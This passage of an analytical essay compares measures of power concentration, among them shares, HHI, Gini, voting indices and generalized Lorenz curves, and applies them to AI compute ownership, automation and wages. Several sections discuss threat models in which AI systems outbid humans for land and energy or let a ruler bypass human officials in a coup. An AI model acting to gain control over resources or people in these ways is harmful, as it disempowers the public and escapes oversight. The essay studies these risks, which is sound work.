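| Contest, difference form, k = 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.03 | Gap between levels |
| Contest with possible draw, s = 100 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Levels and shares |

The shares stay at 20% and 80%, but the same growth triples what the ten can do alone and, under the difference form, almost eliminates their chance of winning against the ninety. Since most parties have both contested and uncontested aims, we may need to measure their influence separately for each kind of aim.

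Past contests could help us choose between the formulas. If campaigns that outspend their rivals two to one win equally often in cheap and expensive elections, the ratio form fits and shares are enough. If they win more often in expensive elections, the gap in spending matters too. But donors may give more to candidates they already expect to win, which would make money look more decisive than it is. Jia and colleagues describe the more general problem: contest functions are difficult to estimate partly because effort and success influence each other.

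## Concentration indices and measures that keep the total

Researchers can compare two rivals' levels of influence directly, but for a society of a hundred people they usually condense the levels into a single index. The most common indices of concentration and inequality use only shares, so they don't change when total influence grows and the shares stay the same. Economists have also developed measures that keep the total, mainly for comparing incomes.

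### Indices built from shares

The simplest index is the top share, such as the percentage of all wealth that the richest 1% hold. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of all parties' shares. The Gini coefficient is half the average difference between the amounts held by two people chosen at random, divided by the average amount. It is zero when everyone has the same amount and close to one when one person in a large population has everything.

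If we multiply everyone's level by the same number, the total grows by the same factor and every share stays the same, so the top share and the HHI don't change. The Gini coefficient doesn't change either, because the average difference and the average level both grow by that factor.

Suppose that, in the society of the ten and the ninety, influence is equal within each group. The top tenth's share is then 20%, the HHI is 0.0111 and the Gini coefficient is 0.1, both before and after everyone's influence triples. Unequal growth, the transfer and growth with a loss all raise these figures to 50%, 0.0278 and 0.4. One divided by the HHI is the number of people with equal influence who would produce the same HHI. That number falls from 90 to 36, whether the ninety have gained 70 units or lost 30.

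Adding people who have no influence changes the Gini coefficient but not the HHI. If two people share all influence equally, the Gini coefficient is zero and the HHI is 0.5. If we also count 98 people who have no influence, the HHI is still 0.5, but the Gini coefficient rises to 0.98. A world with two equal superpowers can therefore look perfectly equal or extremely unequal by the Gini coefficient, depending on whether we count everyone else.

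Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the HHI for each stage of the AI supply chain. Economists who study markets usually write shares as percentages, so a monopoly scores 10,000. US agencies treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. The use of leading AI models scores about 1,150, the same as a market split equally among nearly nine providers, and cloud computing scores 1,410. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174 and advanced chip packaging 8,100. Lithography machines for the most advanced chips score 10,000, because only one company makes them.

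That company would still score 10,000 if it shipped ten times as many machines. Its customers could make far more chips, but they would also lose more if it stopped supplying them. Akimitsu considers losing such an input a greater threat than paying more for it, because the input is only a small part of the final product's cost.

Market share is also an imperfect proxy for influence. The economist Carl Shapiro, whom Akimitsu cites, argues that concentration is not by itself a reliable measure of market power, since an efficient firm may win customers from weaker ones. Measured concentration also depends on where the market's boundaries are drawn. One study that Akimitsu cites found that concentration in the United States rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. Shares can also miss changes in who depends on whom. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and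 colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a country that used to trade with two partners and now relies on one. Its total trade may be about the same, but it is more vulnerable.

### Concentration in voting rules

Voting weights are a poor guide to influence, so applying the HHI to votes requires choosing what the shares should measure. Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, uses minimal winning coalitions, which are winning coalitions that would lose if any member left. Suppose one of these coalitions forms, with each equally likely, and its members divide one unit of power equally. The average amount a voter receives is the voter's Deegan-Packel index. Abe measures concentration as the sum of the squares of these indices.

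Abe's measure is also the probability of picking the same person twice if we draw two minimal winning coalitions at random, allowing the same one twice, and then pick one member at random from each. For example, suppose that proposals in a group of four pass with the support of either voters 1 and 2 or voters 2 and 3. Voter 2 belongs to both coalitions and has a Deegan-Packel index of 1/2, voters 1 and 3 have 1/4 each, and voter 4 has 0, so the measure is 3/8. If the second coalition were voters 3 and 4 instead, everyone would have 1/4 and the measure would be 1/4.

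Abe proves that, apart from a constant multiplier, this is the only measure that meets four conditions:

- A rule that requires everyone's consent is exactly as concentrated as a rule that lets any one member act alone.
- Unanimity between two people is half as concentrated as one person deciding.
- Only the minimal winning coalitions matter, so adding voters who never make a difference changes nothing.
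- A rule's concentration is an average of the concentrations its minimal winning coalitions would have if each were a body that decided unanimously, with more weight on coalitions that overlap.

Abe's first condition assumes that unanimity and a rule under which anyone can act score the same, because the members are interchangeable in both cases. The measure therefore can't distinguish the two rules. Its formula gives 1/n for every rule with n interchangeable members, so a council of five scores 0.2 under unanimity, under majority rule and when anyone can act. Its power to act, in Coleman's sense, is 1/32 under unanimity, 1/2 under majority rule and 31/32 when anyone can act.

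Without the first condition, other measures become possible. Abe mentions one that divides one by the size of each minimal winning coalition and averages the results. For the council of five, it gives 0.2 under unanimity, 0.33 under majority rule and 1 when anyone can act. A dictatorship also scores 1, which seems wrong for a measure of concentration, but the score correctly reflects that one person is enough to take the action. This is important if the action is polluting a stream or releasing a dangerous virus.

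Abe acknowledges that rules with the same concentration can differ greatly in how easily proposals pass, and leaves measuring this "decisiveness" to future research. Coleman's power to act, the proportion of all coalitions that win, already measures something very close to it.

Abe's main application is the UN Security Council. A permanent member has about 100 times the power of an elected member according to the Shapley-Shubik index, 10 times according to the Banzhaf index and 2.5 times according to the Deegan-Packel index. The last two columns below give the sum of squares for shares with these ratios.

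| Index | Permanent member to elected member | Sum of squared shares | Equivalent number of equal members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | 100 to 1 | 0.192 | 5.2 |
| Banzhaf | 10 to 1 | 0.142 | 7.1 |
| Deegan-Packel | 2.5 to 1 | 0.081 | 12.3 |

Abe wants a justified measure because critics of a voting rule can choose the index that makes it look most concentrated, and supporters the one that makes it look least concentrated. But his measure depends on the same choice. It gives the Council a concentration of 0.081, about the same as a body of 12 equal members, whereas the Shapley-Shubik shares give 0.192, about the same as a body of five. He shows that squaring the Shapley-Shubik shares would meet all his conditions except the one about averages. That condition is the least obvious of the four, and someone who doubts it has little reason to prefer his measure to the Shapley-Shubik one.

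The measure leaves out the Council's power to act. In 2005, Brazil, Germany, India and Japan proposed a Council with 11 permanent and 14 other members. The proposal did not specify how many votes a resolution would need, so Abe calculated the measure for every possibility, and concentration was always lower than under the current rule. If all 11 permanent members had a veto and a resolution also needed four other votes, the measure would fall from 0.081 to 0.054, mainly because more countries could block resolutions. The Council's power to act, if members voted at random, would also fall, from 2.59% to about 0.05%.

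### Absolute gaps

The simplest way to keep the total is to subtract rather than divide. The standard deviation, which measures how far levels typically lie from their average, also depends on differences.

| | Average member of the ten | Average member of the ninety | Gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.00 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.33 |
| Both triple | 6.00 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 1.00 |
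| Unequal growth | 15.00 | 1.67 | 13.33 | 4.00 |
| Transfer | 5.00 | 0.56 | 4.44 | 1.33 |
| Growth with a loss | 7.00 | 0.78 | 6.22 | 1.87 |

The gap differs among the three changes that produce the same shares, but it is smaller when the ninety fare worse. It is smallest after the transfer, which hurts them most, and largest after unequal growth, which nearly doubles their influence. The gap also triples when everyone's influence triples.

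The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm thought measures of this kind deserved more attention. As an example, he said the agreement that ended the French general strike of 1968 raised all pay by 13%. Many low-paid workers felt cheated because the same percentage gave their bosses much more money. Kolm called measures "rightist" if they stay the same when everyone's income is multiplied by the same number, and "leftist" if they stay the same when the same amount is added to everyone's income. Most researchers use relative, or rightist, measures, according to *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare*.

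Subramanian (2014), in *Dividing a cake (or) Distributional values in the measurement of economic inequality*, raises objections to both. Suppose one person has nothing and another has 1 unit of cake. If the second person's amount rises to 100, inequality does not change on a relative measure, although the richer person has gained 99 units and the poorer none. The same thing happens with power when a dictator's country becomes more powerful and its people still have no say.

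An absolute measure has the opposite problem: it treats holdings of 0 and 1 as just as unequal as holdings of 99 and 100, which most people would consider almost equal. Subramanian concludes that absolute measures conflict with the principle that similar distributions should have similar inequality. However, his argument depends on judging similarity in proportion to the total. In the usual mathematical sense, the standard deviation is continuous, and *Extreme values, means, and inequality measurement* finds that several other measures based on absolute gaps are too. The objection is better understood as an intuition that a gap of one unit matters less when everyone has a lot.

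That intuition fits influence that people use on separate projects, but not a contest that the larger amount always wins. Kolm also proposed "centrist" measures, which rise when everyone's level is multiplied by the same number above one and fall when the same amount is added to everyone's level. These measures lie between the two extremes, but someone has to choose where.

### Growth incidence and generalized Lorenz curves

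A growth incidence curve shows whether the less influential have gained or lost, which neither kind of inequality measure does. To draw one, researchers rank people from lowest to highest before and after a change, and plot the percentage growth at each rank. The amount of influence has risen at ranks where the curve is above zero, and the share has risen too where the curve is above the growth rate of the total. Under unequal growth, the curve is at 87.5% for the lower nine tenths of the population and 650% for the top tenth, while the total grows by 200%. The lower nine tenths have therefore gained influence but lost share.

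The curve has no value for anyone who starts with nothing, such as a person who has just received the right to vote. A second method, the generalized Lorenz curve, avoids this problem by adding up levels. An ordinary Lorenz curve shows what share of the total the lowest 10%, 20% and so on of the population hold. Anthony Atkinson showed in 1970 that when two distributions have the same total and one has the higher Lorenz curve, everyone who prefers less inequality should prefer that distribution. In 1983 Anthony Shorrocks extended the method to different totals, as Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) describe. He multiplied the Lorenz curve by the average level:

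GL(p) = average level × share of the total held by the lowest fraction p.

The curve's height at p is the combined level of the lowest fraction p of people, divided by the number of people in the whole population, so the curve ends at the average level instead of at 100%.

Bellù and Liberati (2005), in *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions*, compare ordinary and generalized Lorenz curves using five people with incomes of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. If a policy raises the middle income from 9 to 11, nobody loses, but the share of the two poorest falls from 20% to 19.1% while the share of the three poorest rises from 40% to 42.6%. The ordinary curves before and after the policy therefore cross and give no ranking. The generalized curve stays the same for the two poorest and rises from the middle person onwards. If the richest person's income instead drops from 15 to 13, the ordinary curve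 improves although nobody has gained, while the generalized curve gets worse.

Under Shorrocks's theorem, everyone who values higher incomes and dislikes inequality should prefer one distribution to another if its generalized curve is at least as high at every point and higher at some. The results below apply this test to the opening example, with influence in place of income. Each curve consists of two straight lines that meet at 90%, so its heights at 90% and 100% are enough to describe it.

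| | Growth of the ninety | Growth of the ten | Growth of the total | Height at 90% | Height at 100% | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | – | 0.8 | 1.0 | – |
| Both triple | 200% | 200% | 200% | 2.4 | 3.0 | Higher throughout |
| Unequal growth | 87.5% | 650% | 200% | 1.5 | 3.0 | Higher throughout |
| Transfer | −37.5% | 150% | 0% | 0.5 | 1.0 | Lower, then equal at the end |
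| Growth with a loss | −12.5% | 250% | 40% | 0.7 | 1.4 | Lower, then higher |

Unequal growth is better than the starting point everywhere on the curve, while the transfer isn't better at any point. Under growth with a loss, the curves cross at 92%, where the 92 least influential people hold 84 units both before and after. The new distribution is worse than the original below that point and better above it. Someone who cares mainly about the least influential will reject the change, and someone who cares mainly about the total will accept it. The theorem can't be used to decide which of them is right.

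Crossings are fairly common with real incomes. Moore's *Ranking income distributions using the geometric mean and a related general measure* reports that the generalized Lorenz test could rank about 82–84% of the pairs in two international data sets. A stricter test, which requires the income at every rank to be at least as high in one distribution as in the other, could rank about 75–78%.

A clear result from either test doesn't prove shared growth, because the curves compare ranks rather than follow individuals. If A goes from 1 unit to 4 and B from 3 to 2, the lowest level rises from 1 to 2 and the highest from 3 to 4, so both tests show an improvement even though B has lost a third of their influence. Shared growth always raises the generalized curve, but proving it requires data on the same people at both dates.

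The generalized curve can also compare voting rules, with the absolute Banzhaf measure as the level. For a council of five, the curve for majority rule is above those for unanimity and dictatorship at every point, so the test distinguishes majority rule from unanimity, which Abe's measure cannot do. The curves for unanimity and dictatorship cross because four members have slightly more influence under unanimity, while the fifth has much more as a dictator.

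A more basic problem is the assumption that more is always better. If the ten gained a million units and the ninety gained nothing, the generalized curve would be at least as high everywhere, so the test would count this as an improvement. That may be reasonable for income, if the extra money does no harm to others, but it is much less reasonable for influence that the ten could use against the ninety. We can use the test to check whether less influential people have lost in absolute terms, but not whether they should worry about how much the others have gained.

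### National power as a share of the world's resources

Scholars of international relations often measure national power with the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). It averages a state's shares of several world totals, including population, steel production and military spending, so all states' scores add up to one. If every country doubled all these resources, no score would change. The resources are only a proxy for influence, and the Carnegie Endowment judges that aggregate measures like CINC have had "only mixed success".

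Shares can distort even comparisons between two states. Kadera and Sorokin's *Measuring National Power* (2004) shows that CINC produces errors when states enter or leave the group under comparison. In the hypothetical example below, CINC averages the shares of only two resources.

| State | Soldiers | Steel (million tonnes) | Score before C enters | Score after C enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | 35 | 47.5% | 38.75% |
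| B | 40,000 | 65 | 52.5% | 36.25% |
| C | 0 | 100 | – | 25% |

State A appears to overtake B, although neither has gained or lost any soldiers or steel. C's entry halves both states' shares of steel, which lowers B's score more because B's score depended more on steel. Kadera and Sorokin find that such errors create artificial power transitions, hide real ones, and produce false relationships between transitions and conflict.

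They recommend using the geometric mean of the shares instead, which here is the square root of the product of a state's two shares. C's entry then reduces A's and B's scores by the same proportion, so B stays ahead. This method solves the problem of changing membership, but the scores still don't show growth in the total. A state with none of one resource, like C, would also score zero however much it had of the other.

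Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, argues that standard indicators exaggerate the power of poor, populous countries because they count gross resources without subtracting the costs of supporting and protecting the population. He finds that net resources predict the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years more accurately than gross resources do. His approach also suggests that the United States' lead over other countries is much larger than people usually assume. This is useful evidence that net resources are a better proxy, although winning disputes is only one kind of influence.

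Growth can also change countries' shares of net resources without changing their shares of gross output. Suppose country A has a billion people who each produce $2,000 a year, country B has 100 million who each produce $10,000, and everyone needs $1,800 a year to live. A's gross output is $2 trillion and B's is $1 trillion, but after living costs A has $0.2 trillion left and B has $0.82 trillion. If production per person doubles in both countries and living costs per person stay the same, A has $2.2 trillion left and B has $1.82 trillion. Their shares of gross output haven't changed, but A now has more than B to spend on influence.

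### Who owns AI computing power

Published estimates of computing power, a major input to AI, let readers compare shares with amounts. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63% of the world's AI computing power in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the fourth quarter of 2025, so everyone else's share fell from 37% to 29%.

The others still gained in amount if the total grew by more than 28% (37/29 is about 1.28), which it almost certainly did. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a regularly updated collection of findings, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold each year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it increased about fivefold over the seven quarters. The five companies' computing power would then have grown 5.6-fold and everyone else's 3.9-fold, which is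 a milder version of unequal growth.

The absolute totals are less reassuring than they look, because the estimates add up chips sold in recent years, so a company's total can hardly fall even if its chips become too slow to compete. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. They probably had more computing power than before, but that wouldn't help them much if training a competitive model required a fixed percentage of the world's total.

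The amount also depends on the unit. Epoch AI converts each chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, based on how many simple calculations it can perform per second at its peak. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity measured this way grew 2.6-fold in a year. The capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

Owning chips is only a proxy for influence over AI, and it differs from using them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, so the chips OpenAI rents from Microsoft count as Microsoft's. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had access to fewer than 4 million. A cloud company has some influence over its customers because it can refuse to renew their contracts,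 but it doesn't decide what their models learn to do.

The shares also change when computing power is counted by location instead of by owner. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, roughly double the share that Chinese companies own in the other data set. The two figures cover different periods and use different methods, so the difference doesn't show that China's share has grown. A government may care most about chips on its own territory, which it can regulate or seize, while a company's competitors care about who can use them.

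### Wealth and the money left over for influence

In the Federal Reserve figures for late 2025 cited at the start, the richest 1% of American households held 31.7% of household wealth, and the other 99% held about $119 trillion. If the top 1%'s share rose to 35%, the other 99% would still be richer in total as long as total wealth grew by more than 5.1% after inflation. If everyone's wealth grew by 10%, shares would not change, but the average household in the top 1% would gain about 46 times as many dollars as the average household in the other 99%.

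Wealth too is only a proxy for influence, because people spend most of their money on other things. In *Inequality metrics and the question of power*, Hickel makes an argument about people that resembles Beckley's about states. He imagines a poor person whose income rises from $5,000 to $10,000 and a rich person whose income rises from $100,000 to $150,000. The ratio between their incomes falls from 20 to 15, so relative inequality falls, but the gap grows from $95,000 to $140,000. Hickel argues that the poor person will spend the extra money on rent, food and other needs, while the rich person can spend nearly all of theirs on lobbying or think tanks. He concludes that relative measures get the connection between income and power backwards, and that even absolute measures understate inequality of power.

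His conclusion depends on how much people need to live. If they need $10,000 a year, the poor person has nothing to spare before or after, while the rich person's spare money rises from $90,000 to $140,000. If they need only $4,000, the poor person's spare money rises from $1,000 to $6,000 and the rich person's from $96,000 to $146,000. The ratio between them then falls from 96 to about 24, a larger relative improvement than in their incomes. The absolute gap in spare money widens in both cases, by $50,000 in the first and $45,000 in the second.

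Hickel also suggests that when the rich spend more on influence, they raise its price. If a campaign that used to cost $1,000 now costs $10,000, the poor person in the second case can no longer afford one, despite having six times as much to spare. Deflating incomes by the price of food and rent wouldn't reveal this loss. An absolute measure of political influence would need a price index for things such as advertising, lobbying and legal advice.

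## When a falling share under AI-driven growth counts as concentration

A price index for influence would show how much lobbying or legal advice people can afford. AI could also change where their money comes from and who decides how the economy uses its resources. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results of AI taking over human work. Under relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy because they own capital or receive government payments, but AI systems control a growing share of the economy's resources and make a growing share of its decisions. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and firms stop producing some goods people need because other uses of the same resources are more profitable.

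Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools let these peoples make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely, yet their cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. Kulveit and colleagues concede that a similar fate for human culture as a whole would not obviously be bad in itself, but worry that people would be much less able to steer it. They judge relative economic disempowerment more harshly, as an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards don't fall.

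If nobody controls the AI systems, people can lose influence without any small group gaining it. If a few people or companies control them, the question is whether a smaller share for everyone else is enough to count as concentration.

### Three definitions of concentration

When influence is measured as a share, it becomes more concentrated if a few parties' share of the total grows. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, gives two benchmarks for how widely economic power is spread today: no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about $680 billion, or 0.6% of a world GDP of $110 trillion. That percentage overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes what Walmart pays its suppliers, while GDP counts only the value each firm adds.

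Suppose an AI company that now earns almost nothing comes to earn $33 trillion while world GDP triples to $330 trillion. Its share would be 10%, far above the benchmark, but everyone else's combined income would have risen from $110 trillion to $297 trillion. Under a share definition, this is a huge concentration of economic power, whether or not anyone has lost by it.

A loss definition requires that other people end up with less power. Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for the extreme case in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, that power must severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The company with 10% of world GDP meets the first condition, but not the other two unless its wealth lets it override what most people want.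 Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to secure favoured outcomes, including over the resistance of others. People can therefore lose power while their incomes rise, if those they need to resist have become much stronger.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line between gaining power and taking it. It tested how 24 language models respond to requests for help. The models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user would gain power and nobody would lose any, 14.5% of those in which someone else would lose power without the user gaining any, and 23.6% of those in which the user would take power from someone else. When the user wanted to take power from a whole society, they refused 41.3%. All three kinds of request would raise the user's share of power, so the models were responding to something that shares don't capture. The results show that the distinction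 is workable when a request makes clear who will lose, which is often the hardest thing to find out with economic growth. They don't prove that a loss definition is correct.

Under a dependence definition, power becomes more concentrated when more people's options come to depend on the will of fewer parties. This extends the republican idea of freedom, which Pettit (2024) explains in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* with a metaphor of doors. Isaiah Berlin held that a choice is free if every option is an open door. Pettit replies that a doorkeeper may be able to shut any of the doors at will. Someone who walks through then does so only because the doorkeeper allows it, even if the doorkeeper is kind and never shuts one.

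The difficulty with a dependence definition is that everyone depends on others for almost everything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a global catastrophe, notes that dependence does not necessarily disempower people, because they routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. A town depends on its water company, but the company can't cut off a critic if a regulator would stop it. The definition should therefore be based on whether the stronger party can act at its own discretion.

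### An income that can be withdrawn

The three definitions can disagree about the same person. A hypothetical citizen earns a wage that lets her attain any of eight goals. Many employers want her skills, so no single employer can take these goals away. AI then takes over her work, and whoever controls the AI systems pays her an income. She can now attain any of 64 goals, but the payer can stop the income at any time. Without it, she could attain only one goal, because she has no savings and nobody would hire her.

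She can now reach 64 goals, up from 8 (6 bits, up from 3). But she can guarantee only 1 whatever the payer does, down from 8 (0 bits, down from 3). Under a loss definition, whether she has gained or lost depends on which of these numbers we count.

The table compares her case with three variations. All citizens are in her position, and together they start with 60% of total income. Total income quadruples in the first two rows, doubles in the third and stays the same in the fourth.

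| Case | Citizens' share of income | Goals within reach | Guaranteed goals | Concentration by share? | By loss? | By dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer can stop the income | 60% to 30% | 8 to 64 | 8 to 1 | Yes | Only in guaranteed goals | Yes |
| Citizens securely own its source | 60% to 30% | 8 to 64 | 8 to 64 | Yes | No | No |
| Payer can stop it, but shares hold steady | 60% to 60% | 8 to 64 | 8 to 1 | No | Only in guaranteed goals | Yes |
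| Wages halve, many employers remain | 60% to 30% | 8 to 4 | 8 to 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

If a government taxed AI companies and paid citizens enough to keep their share at 60%, citizens would be just as dependent as in the first case. Secure ownership removes that dependence even though their share halves. If the worry is dependence, the terms on which people receive their income matter more than their share.

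An average over possible outcomes hides most of this. Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power, with their suggested exponent of 2, would give the citizen 5.70 bits at a 10% chance of losing the income and 4.07 bits at a 50% chance. By this measure, she would have less power than before only if the chance were greater than two in three. Guaranteed capacity has the opposite fault, since it is zero bits whether the payer is almost certain to stop the income or has a one-in-a-million chance of stopping it.

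The payer may be able to use its power without stopping anyone's income. Pettit argues that attaching a penalty to an option replaces it with a different and worse one. If the payer would cut off anyone who joined a protest, a citizen can no longer protest without losing her income. She may stay at home even if no one has threatened her, and someone checking the payment records would find nothing wrong.

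Legal protection could make the income more secure. *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?* (2025) reports that some republican theorists favour a basic income because welfare bureaucracies can threaten claimants' freedom. An unconditional payment would leave officials with less discretion, but a legislature could still repeal it. Whether that counts as dependence on someone else's will is determined by how much control citizens have over the legislature. Wages were not perfectly secure either, since the citizen might not have found another employer in a deep recession. The example therefore overstates her initial security by giving her eight guaranteed goals.

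### The case for accepting a smaller share

Defenders of broad growth can argue that people should care about what they can do, which AI could greatly increase even as their share falls. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), every standard model of automation and growth implies that labour's share falls towards zero if automation goes far enough. If machines can do everything people do and outnumber them, the machines' owners will earn more than the workers, just as the world's non-Italians together earn more than its Italians. Italians are not poor, which suggests that a small share may be harmless, but they have their own state and workers as a group do not.

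*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do any kind of work, given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. AI eventually does every kind of work that growth depends on, which Restrepo calls bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Wages don't fall to zero, because computing power remains scarce and an employer will pay a worker up to the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. Restrepo finds that average wages are higher than before such AI existed, even though labour's share of income approaches zero. But a person's wage could still fall if AI became more efficient at their job and not at other work.

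Wages can also rise while labour's share falls before full automation. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a 10% increase in AI capital raises output by about 1.38% and wages by 0.35%, so labour's share falls by about 1%. The result depends on how easily AI can replace workers, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is between 1 and about 3, more AI raises wages but lowers labour's share, as in the unequal growth case of the ten and the ninety. Above about 3, wages fall too.

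Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, go further and argue that a smaller labour share has helped workers. The wage equals labour's share times output per hour, so when the share falls, the wage still rises if output per hour grows enough. They estimate that in the United States a 1% fall in labour's share raises wages by 2.4%, and that the falling share produced about 16% of the growth in real wages between 1954 and 2019. Labour's share rose slightly in eleven other industrialized countries between 1995 and 2021, which they estimate held wages back. If they are right, policies to protect labour's share could make workers poorer.

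The size and even the direction of this estimate are doubtful because they depend on the unit of capital. In the simplest version of the formula, a 1% fall in labour's share changes wages by λ ln(k) − 1 per cent, where λ is labour's share and k is capital per hour of work. If λ is 0.6 and k is $200, wages rise by 2.2%. If we write the same capital as 0.2 thousand dollars, wages fall by 2.0%. This happens because the formula holds productivity fixed while the share changes, and what counts as fixed productivity depends on the unit. Wages can rise while labour's share falls even if this estimate is wrong. Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets, and expect a falling share to reduce wages if firms' market power causes the fall.

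Defenders can add that people would keep their political rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal liability of AI agents, points out that humans will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. They could, for example, ban it from critical sectors or require licences. They could also own part of the capital. Autor and Kausik mention Norway, a democracy that invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. 80,000 Hours considers extreme concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems, but accepts that competition between AI companies could give ordinary consumers ever smarter models and reduce the differences in what people can do.

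This is a good argument against treating every fall in share as a harm. Freezing shares could mean giving up medicines, leisure and income that people would rather have than a constant share. The argument is strongest when people own some of the capital, can choose among many suppliers and control a government that can act against any supplier. Those conditions concern who can stop whom, and higher incomes alone don't guarantee them.

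### Competing for what cannot grow

Some things people want are in fixed supply, so a smaller share of income can mean getting less of them. This applies to political contests, where influence depends on relative strength, and to the land and energy that AI systems might compete for.

Suppose a tenant earns £30,000 a year and pays £10,000 in rent. The tenant's income then doubles while society's total income quadruples. If the supply of land is fixed and rents rise in line with total income, the tenant now earns £60,000 and pays £40,000, which leaves £20,000, the same as before. If total income had grown fivefold, the rent would be £50,000 and the tenant would have only £10,000 left. The tenant's falling share of total income would then leave them worse off in absolute terms, even though their income had doubled.

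Other prices might fall enough to make up for this. Kulveit and colleagues expect some goods, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, to be abundant even under absolute disempowerment. A count of reachable goals could therefore rise while people struggle to afford a home. The land problem is less serious if data centres use little of the land people want, or if governments reserve enough land and energy for households.

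### Losing the power to stop work

Workers can influence employers and governments by refusing to work, which is a power to prevent in Coleman's sense. Higher pay doesn't preserve this power if machines can do the work instead. 80,000 Hours argues that strikes would be ineffective in a fully automated economy because people would have no valuable labour to withhold.

Restrepo's model shows how this could happen while wages stay the same. In the simplest case, where AI does some of every kind of work, output is

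Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the supply of computing power, H is the amount of computing power needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output from each unit. Suppose H is 100 and A is 1.

| Computing power (Q) | Output | Total wages | Labour's share | Output lost if everyone stops work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1% |

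Workers earn 100 units in every row, but the proportion of output that a general strike would stop falls from a half to a hundredth. In this economy, that proportion equals labour's share, so workers' leverage is measured by their share rather than their total wages.

While people still do essential work that machines can't, their leverage can exceed their share of income. A general strike could stop almost all production even if labour's share were only 50%, and a small group such as air traffic controllers can have great leverage with a tiny share. A falling share therefore becomes a good guide to leverage only once AI can do all the essential work.

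Governments and companies have needed people's cooperation as well as their output, which has given people leverage. Kulveit and colleagues attribute the spread of public education and political rights partly to states' need for skilled workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers. Large projects have also needed many people to go along with them. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours. Stead and Hobbs call the loss of this leverage "human redundancy". They also say that a head of state could use loyal AI systems to do without the generals and senior officials who might otherwise lead a coup. Powerful people could therefore lose leverage too, which gives many of them a reason to resist.

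People would still have their votes, but a vote affects policy only if officials carry out the result. 80,000 Hours also warns that AI progress could outpace election cycles, and that lobbying and misinformation could distort the results. Resource-rich states offer some evidence of what happens when a government doesn't depend on its people's work. Autor and Kausik observe that mineral-rich economies typically have low labour shares and poor records of democratic freedom. Norway is an exception, and it was already a democracy when it found oil. Its experience suggests strong institutions can survive a large non-labour income, but we can't tell from one country how often they would survive the loss of most paid work.

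### How much work AI can already replace

Recent progress makes the loss of leverage less remote. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When the index was introduced, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which Anthropic published on November 9, 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% at high effort, and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on about 21% each. A client still can't count on AI for any particular project, since even Fable 5.2 failed on more than half. But a client who can try AI first has less need to hire someone, which could weaken a freelancer's bargaining position on price.

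The index measures what AI can do, not how many clients have switched or how freelancers' pay has changed. It leaves out physical work and jobs that depend on long relationships with colleagues. Freelancers also already had little collective leverage, since a client could usually hire someone else.

Success rates may also mislead us about how quickly workers' leverage will disappear. Suppose a product requires ten projects of this kind, and AI succeeds on each independently. With a 41.3% success rate, it would complete all ten only about once in 7,000 attempts. At 90% it would complete them about one time in three, and at 99% nine times in ten. A firm might therefore need people for almost every product until AI was close to perfect, and then suddenly need hardly any. In practice, the firm could let AI try again or hire a few people to finish the failed projects, so the number of workers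 it needed might fall much sooner, although those who remained could still stop production.

### Whether people can reverse the change

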